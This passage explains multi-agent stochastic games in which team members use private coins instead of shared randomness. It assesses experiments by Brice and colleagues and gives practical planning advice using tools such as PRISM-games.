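In five of the seven games Brice and colleagues tested, the running times with private coins and with shared randomness were close. With 1,728 states, private coins took 1.6 times as long as shared randomness, but with 512 states, shared randomness took 1.6 times as long as private coins. These figures hardly support their conclusion that the time grows much faster with private coins, as one would expect of a harder problem. One run per game is also weak evidence, since a SAT solver's running time can depend on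 small details of the formula.

The games may be too easy to reveal the difference. In the largest one, a player has fewer than four moves per node on average, and the almost-sure problem becomes hard only when team members have many actions. The clique games would be a better test. The runs do show that the method is practical for some games of moderate size, including one with more than 97,000 transitions. PRISM-games, which assumes that team members can share random bits, took 42 seconds on that game.

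In October 2026, Brice and colleagues proposed extending the multi-agent model checkers PRISM-games and MCMAS to teams with individual randomness. A SAT or integer-programming solver could search for the ranks that certify limit-sure winning.

### What a planner can do now

A user first needs to find out what the components will share when they run, and whether the opponent can read it. If some members share a secret list of random bits and others do not, the planner can merge only those who share it. For example, two robots with a common list and a third without it become a team of two members, one of which controls two robots. Merging works if the groups that share a list do not overlap. Brice and colleagues treat overlapping groups in *Dicey Games*, but only for a single round.

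If the strategy returned by a tool such as PRISM-games has a product distribution over joint actions in every state, the members can carry it out with private coins and achieve the probability the tool reports. Otherwise, the planner should not just give each member its own part of the strategy. At the guarded door, the shared plan has each robot cross half the time, but never both together. If the robots toss separate fair coins instead, they succeed with probability only 1/2, although a plan made for private coins can bring that probability arbitrarily close to 1.

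The planner should then compute both values. Existing tools can compute the shared value, preferably with error bounds. Local search is a reasonable start for the private value, but it should begin from several points, including plans that use only a few actions. In the three-member pursuit game, a plan with two nodes beats the four-node plan that the optimiser found.

Checking a private plan is much easier than finding the best one. Once the planner has chosen a memoryless strategy for every team member, the game becomes a Markov decision process for the opponent, and a standard model checker can compute the lowest success probability the opponent can force. The plan guarantees the team at least that probability, even if a better plan exists.

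The components can do without a shared source of random bits if the two values are close, but a short secret seed may be the easiest improvement if they are far apart. In the three-member pursuit game, two secret bits are enough to choose one of the four nodes and raise the guarantee from 0.125 to 0.75. Longer games may need fresh bits for later rounds.

If the components cannot share secret random bits, the planner may still be able to change the task, for instance by letting the components take turns or by making failures reversible.
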